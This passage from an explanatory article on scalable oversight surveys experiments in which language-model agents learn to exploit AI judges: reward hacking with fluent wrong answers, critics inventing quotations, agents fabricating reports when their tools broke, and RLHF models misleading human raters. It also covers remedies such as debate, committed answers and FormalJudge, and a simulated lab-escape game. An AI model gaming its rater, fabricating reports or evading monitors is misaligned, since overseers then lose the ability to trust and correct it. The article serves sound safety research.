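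The operators could keep rating and correcting A after they deploy it, which would help with mistakes they can undo. To prevent mistakes they can't undo, Christiano proposed *adversarial training*, in which another system looks for situations where A would behave unacceptably and the developers train A on them in advance. This other system can't factor RSA-2048 any more than we can, so it would describe a situation, such as "A has seen the factors of RSA-2048", and use tools for reading A's internal workings to find out how A would respond. It also has to avoid descriptions like "A has just done something terrible", which rule out acceptable behaviour by definition.

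Shah became more optimistic about this plan when Christiano revised it, but still thought a guarantee would be hard to get, because adversarial training has to remove every vulnerability. It might be enough to find the situations in which A would deliberately work against its operators, and these could be easier to recognise than mistakes in general. Shah thought this was a question for experiments, but added that success in every case people try wouldn't rule out a failure triggered by something as rare as the factoring of RSA-2048.

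## What do experiments with stronger and weaker raters show?

No one has shown that any overseer is universal, but researchers can train agents on ratings from AI judges of different sizes and observe the results. To tell whether an agent is improving or only learning to get higher ratings, they need a separate measure of how good its work is. Most therefore use mathematics or programming problems, withhold the answer key from the judge, and compare the judge's ratings with the key throughout training.

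A fair test also needs a second run in which the reward comes from the answer key. Without that run, researchers would blame the judge even if the agent failed to improve because it was too small or training was too short.

### Does a larger judge resist better?

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026) compares two explanations of how fast and how far an agent learns to exploit a judge. The first is that this depends on the capability gap between judge and agent, and the second is that it depends on the judge, whatever the agent's capability.

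The agents were small language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They were first trained on 2,000 worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, then with GRPO on another 5,473 problems. The judge was given the problem and the agent's solution and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward increased with the probability the judge gave to "yes". For each pairing of judge and agent, the study set a pass mark that 80% of the agent's correct solutions reached at the start, then tracked how many wrong solutions reached it. The table shows 7 of the 12 pairings, with accuracy measured on 200 separate test problems.

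| Judge | Agent | Size of judge relative to agent | Agent's accuracy at the start and after 150 steps | Wrong solutions passed at the start and late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 0.5B | 3.1 | 33%, 9% | 45%, 99% |
| Qwen, 3B | 0.5B | 6.3 | 33%, 25% | 27%, 86% |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.5B | 15.5 | 33%, 33% | 16%, 47% |
| OLMo, 7B | 0.5B | 14.9 | 33%, 21% | 27%, 89% |
| Llama, 8B | 0.5B | 16.4 | 33%, 30% | 28%, 76% |
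| Qwen, 7B | 1.5B | 4.9 | 61%, 61% | 22%, 54% |
| Qwen, 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.4 | 61%, 47% | 55%, 99% |

No pairing raised the agent's average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any stage, although the judges accepted more and more of the answers. The 1.5B agent gained 5.4 points with the answer key as the reward, so the judges caused its failure to improve under them. The 0.5B agent gained only 2.2 points from the answer key, which could be chance, so we can't attribute its lack of progress to the judges. But they did cause its decline, since it finished at 32% with the answer key and at 2% with its smallest judge, a 1B model.

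The wrong solutions that passed were mostly fluent and confident, with a mistake in the set-up or the arithmetic. The agents didn't find any unusual tricks.

Someone watching only accuracy on the training problems would have missed all this, because it rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings. With the 3B judge, for example, the 1.5B agent went from 51% to 74%. During training, an agent samples its answers at random from its policy. In the four pairings that the study checked, the agent had mostly just come to sample more often the answers to which it already gave the highest probability, and those answers were hardly more accurate than before.

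### The judge or the gap

The study measured a judge's skill by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Judges with a higher initial AUC later accepted fewer wrong solutions, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 pairings. Initial AUC was more weakly correlated with the gap, at −0.30 with an uncertainty range of −0.80 to 0.34.

For the speed of the hacking, the study had picked two comparisons in advance. In one of them, the 0.5B agent with the 3B judge faced the 1.5B agent with the 7B judge. If p is the agent's accuracy, the study defines the gap as

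$$\ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 2.40 for the 3B judge and its agent and 1.49 for the 7B judge and its agent. If a wide gap protected a judge, the 3B judge should have held out at least as long. In fact its agent needed less than a third of the time to get half of the wrong solutions that the judge would once have rejected past it. The other comparison pointed the same way.

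This still doesn't settle the question. The study used only two agents, so the second term in the formula takes only two values, and the gap mostly rises and falls with the judge's skill. With 12 pairings, the study could not statistically separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the judge's skill. The one judge smaller than its agent did about as badly as a 1.5B judge, but both accepted nearly every wrong solution, which left little room for a difference. All the judges answered in one word without reasoning first, the task was always grade-school mathematics, and nothing penalised the agent for drifting from its starting policy.

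Even so, the results count against reading Christiano's condition as a condition on size. A judge 15 times as large as the agent ended up passing 47% of the agent's wrong solutions, and another of nearly the same relative size passed 89%. A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a judge will resist exploitation either. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* reports that Huang and colleagues (2026) found that agents still exploit the more accurate AI checkers of mathematical answers, especially checkers with extra training for the job. We would expect this from the earlier derivation, because an overseer's average accuracy doesn't determine which of its errors the agent can learn to predict.

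### A judge that could have solved the problem

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a judge that can do the task but fails at rating it. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and was trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou made the agent answer without reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers that the judge could accept. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but accuracy was still 20%. When Zhou replaced the judge with the answer key, this inflation in the acceptance rate disappeared and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

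A short calculation shows when an agent has most to gain from such a judge. Let q be the agent's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f of all answers, and overstates the accuracy by

$$(1-q)f-qm\;\le\;1-q.$$

An agent that is right 20% of the time can overstate its results by up to 80 points, and this one overstated them by about 74. When Zhou let the agent reason, it was right about 84% of the time and overstated its results by about 9 points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks near the limit of the agent's ability, where developers also most want training to help.

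Zhou then showed the trained agent's answers to other judges. A model with 14 billion parameters accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards, though the agent had never trained against it. Judges from two other model families also accepted more wrong answers after training. A panel that accepted an answer only if judges from all three families did accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. When Zhou used that panel as the reward, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%.

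A panel helps if its members make different mistakes, as in the earlier calculation with three independent checking teams. Zhou's judges all responded to how plausible an answer looked. If plausibility raises each judge's chance of accepting, making an answer more plausible also raises the panel's chance of accepting it, under any voting rule where an extra yes never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Adding judges of the same kind can lower the panel's acceptance rate at the start of training, but training pushes it back up.

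### Committing to an answer first

The same 4B model solved 93% of these problems when Zhou let it work them out. Telling the judge to recompute the answer before giving its verdict barely helped, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. But when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2% of them, even though it could see the agent's answer throughout.

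A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that exactly match its own can accept a wrong answer only by making the same error. Its acceptance rate for wrong answers therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which is about 7% for this model. A rate of 72% shows that seeing the agent's answer influenced the judge's own.

Before training, the judge accepted right answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but after training the difference was 6 points. When the judge solved each problem without seeing the agent's answer and then compared the two, the difference stayed at 96 points. Zhou also trained an agent on these independent verdicts, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The agent's accuracy didn't rise, however, so an agent can't necessarily learn from a reward that resists exploitation.

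These results separate ability from information more clearly than any of the earlier examples. The judge could have worked out the right answer but hadn't done so when it gave its rating, so it lacked a logical fact. The condition for direct supervision concerns what H knows when it rates, so a capable overseer can fail to meet it by not working out the answer first.

The remedy depends on the judge being able to do the task. In a similar test on programming problems, Zhou let each judge choose the best of 16 programs and measured how much the judge overstated the programs' success. Committing to a solution first reduced the overstatement from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The remedy also requires a task where two solvers would give the answer in the same form. For example, painting its own picture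 before looking at A's doesn't help H tell whether A's is a copy.

### Paying a critic to find faults

An agent trained on ratings gets a lower rating if it reveals a short proof that its work is faulty. *Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, adds a second model that is rewarded for revealing such a proof. The agent defends its work, this critic attacks it, and a judge reads both sides and decides.

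Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic improves a weaker judge's verdicts on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the agent argued for its own answer without an opponent. In debate, a critic said whether it agreed and why. The researchers scored the judge by averaging its performance on correct and incorrect answers, so that a judge that accepts everything does badly. They also read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer itself.

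| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked the answer: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | programming | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

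The gains in the top three rows came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the bottom two rows, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had the critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

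More argument didn't help. One objection from the critic helped the judge as much as a full exchange with rebuttals, and on the programming problems a second consultant didn't make up for the lack of a critic. We would expect this if debate works by supplying a fact, such as a test case on which the program fails. Further argument adds little once the judge has seen and confirmed such a case, and it won't produce one if the critic can't find any.

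### Training with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained an agent on a judge's verdicts, which Elasky and colleagues did not do. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems. The agent was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The agent started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so the judge was weaker than the agent for most of the training.

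The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the agent's reward was the share of votes in its favour. Without a critic, the ratings kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The agent learned to write authoritatively and to add text that imitated the judge's commentary. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With debate, one network learned both roles. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the agent's turn earned 0.75 and the critic's turn 0.25. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the answer key as the reward. Debate therefore recovered

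$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 45\%$$

of the loss from using a judge. The researchers thought it mattered more that accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task without an answer key, developers can't see the peak, so they wouldn't know when to stop.

If the agent and critic share a network, the critic has whatever the agent has memorised, which would help it recognise a copied picture. But it can't read the agent's hidden reasoning about the particular solution, so it may still miss a shortcut that only that reasoning would reveal.

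The gains stopped after about 40% of the training steps, well short of the level reached with the answer key, and the researchers couldn't say why. They also had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every exchange by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers think that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

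They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and asking for verdicts of under 50 words. The agent exploited this judge faster, and a rebuttal from the agent now raised accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge and one objection. Rebuttals had added nothing with the normal judge, as Elasky and colleagues also found. But the critic facing the weak judge also learned to invent quotations and errors, and the judge often believed it. Weakening the judge reduces its skill and also changes the gap between its skill and the agent's, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two made the exploitation faster.

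The comparison method described at the beginning was one of the remedies that failed. The agent learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side than when it rated one at a time, because the judge based its choices on something other than correctness. Comparing two actions cancels an error only if the error is the same for both, and an agent can learn the style that wins comparisons.

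### Reading the log one question at a time

In *FormalJudge*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had models of different sizes judge, from records of agents' work, whether each agent had been honest. (Jiayi Zhou, the first author, is not the Zhou of the experiments above.) The agents had to read a file and report on it. In half the records, the researchers had broken the agents' tools, and the agents made up a report anyway. Four sizes of one model, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, served as both agents and judges, giving 16 pairings.

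Judges that gave an overall verdict were right 78–85% of the time about the 7B agent and 62–71% of the time about the 72B agent, whose fabrications were more coherent. *FormalJudge* instead has the judge answer narrow questions about whether a tool failed, whether the agent gave a substantial answer, and whether it told the user about the problem. For each question, the judge sees only the relevant part of the record. A logic program then combines the replies and classifies the agent as deceptive if, for instance, a tool failed and the agent gave a substantial answer without mentioning the failure. This method was right 91–96% of the time, even when the 7B model judged the 72B one.

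Using a stronger judge did not remove the need for the questions. Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model than any of these agents, was right 71% of the time about the 7B agent and 63% of the time about the 72B agent when it judged directly. With the questions, it was right 97% and 94% of the time. The failed tools were already in the record, but a judge that read the polished report often gave them too little weight.

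However, the comparison overstates the method's advantage. The researchers labelled a record deceptive if the tools were broken and the agent gave a full answer without admitting it, which is nearly the rule that the logic program applies. A judge given only the words "honest" and "deceptive" has to guess that definition. Also, no one trained an agent against *FormalJudge*. An agent trained this way might learn to mention a problem in words too vague to warn the user but clear enough to get a "yes".

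### How oversight changes with the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to express the effect of a capability gap in numbers. They set models against each other in four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent, and gave each model a score for each role, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's score is s_H and its opponent's is s_A, the overseer wins with probability

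$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(s_A-s_H)/400}}.$$

An overseer wins 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind and 91% of the time when it is 400 points ahead. These scores measure skill at one game. The researchers compared them with each model's general ability, using its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

The advantage an overseer gets from being smarter depends on the task, and we can't infer it from general ability. In a game where one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects it, the hider's score rose much faster with general ability than the inspector's. The stronger hiders didn't conceal their faults any better, but they more often produced faults that worked. When a judge had to decide between two debaters, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge.

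Engels and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a weak overseer checked a slightly stronger model, which then checked a stronger one, and so on up to a model 400 points above the first in general ability. With the best number of steps, the whole chain would succeed 9.4% of the time in a simulated escape from a laboratory, 10.0% in the hidden-fault game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time.

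Christiano's plan is also a chain, in which each overseer helps to train the next agent. If each of five stages succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time. But in his plan H is stronger than A at every stage, whereas Engels and colleagues studied overseers weaker than the models they oversee. They also prompted models to play their roles and didn't train them on the verdicts, so their percentages are better evidence about the general pattern than about any real plan's chance of success.

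### When a reward model stands in for the overseer

Even if H knows everything relevant that A knows, a reward model that stands in for H may know less. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model's prediction. The error that A can predict is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\hat r-U\mid I_A\,]=\mathbb{E}[\,\hat r-r\mid I_A\,]+\mathbb{E}[\,r-U\mid I_A\,].$$

A well-informed H makes the last term zero for every action. It does nothing about the term before it.

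In the copied-picture example, a search tool that finds the source of any copy would let H rate every picture correctly. But a reward model that sees only the pictures can't distinguish polished originals from copies. If 20% of the polished pictures in its training data were copies, it will predict 0.74 for all polished pictures, as H did without the tool. An agent that copies well but paints badly will then go back to copying.

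The developers could have H rate some of the new pictures and retrain the reward model on them, but the model would then rate all polished pictures lower, which would deter good painters too. To fix the problem, they would need to show the reward model what the search tool found, which may take nearly as many resources as asking H.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how the true quality of an agent's work changes as the agent trains against a reward model. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its ratings, and then trained agents against those. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rises roughly with the square root of the agent's KL divergence from its starting policy and then falls, while the trained reward model's score keeps rising. *The Veto Variable*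 (2026) points out that the "truth" in this experiment was itself a model, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to real systems. The artificial set-up is useful for the present question because the rater's own rating counts as the truth. The last term in the equation is therefore zero by construction, and the whole decline comes from using a trained reward model in place of the rater.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines even in methods that train an agent directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

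Newer measurements suggest that the size of the reward model matters more than the agent's. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2025) studied creative writing with models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They found that the reward model's size mattered most, even when it was already far larger than the agent. A conference rejected the paper, so its results deserve some caution. But Gao and colleagues had also found that larger reward models were harder to exploit, and that a 6B agent exploited them about as much as a 1.2B one, although they mentioned other findings that disagreed.

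### When people are the raters

Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead human raters too. As with the copied pictures, the models don't need to intend this, because training reinforces whatever the raters accept.

Zhou presents the experiment with the 4B judge as a counterpart to this work, with an AI judge replacing the human. The experiment is newer and measures the effect round by round, but it can't show whether people would benefit as much from committing to an answer first. People will probably notice when an answer differs from their own solution to a mathematics problem, but they can't write their own version of every long research report they rate.

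The table compares the main experiments. Only some of them trained the agent on the ratings.

| Study | Rater relative to agent | Extra information for the rater | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* | 1 to 16 times as large in 11 pairings, 0.4 times in one | none | training raised acceptance of wrong answers to between 47% and 99%; accuracy flat or lower |
| Zhou, ordinary judging | same model | none | training raised acceptance of wrong answers from 65% to 91%; accuracy flat |
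| Zhou, independent verdicts | same model | its own answer | accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training; accuracy flat |
| Elasky and colleagues | weaker | a critic's objections | better verdicts in 3 of 5 pairings; no training |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | weaker for most of the training | a critic's objections, up to 150 words | recovered 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge |
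| Zhou and colleagues, *FormalJudge* | from a tenth of the size to ten times | answers to narrow questions about the record | 91–96% correct, compared with 62–85% for direct verdicts; no training |
| Engels and colleagues | 400 points weaker at the start of the chain | help from intermediate overseers | estimated success of 9–14% in three games and 52% in debate, where guessing gives 50%; no training |
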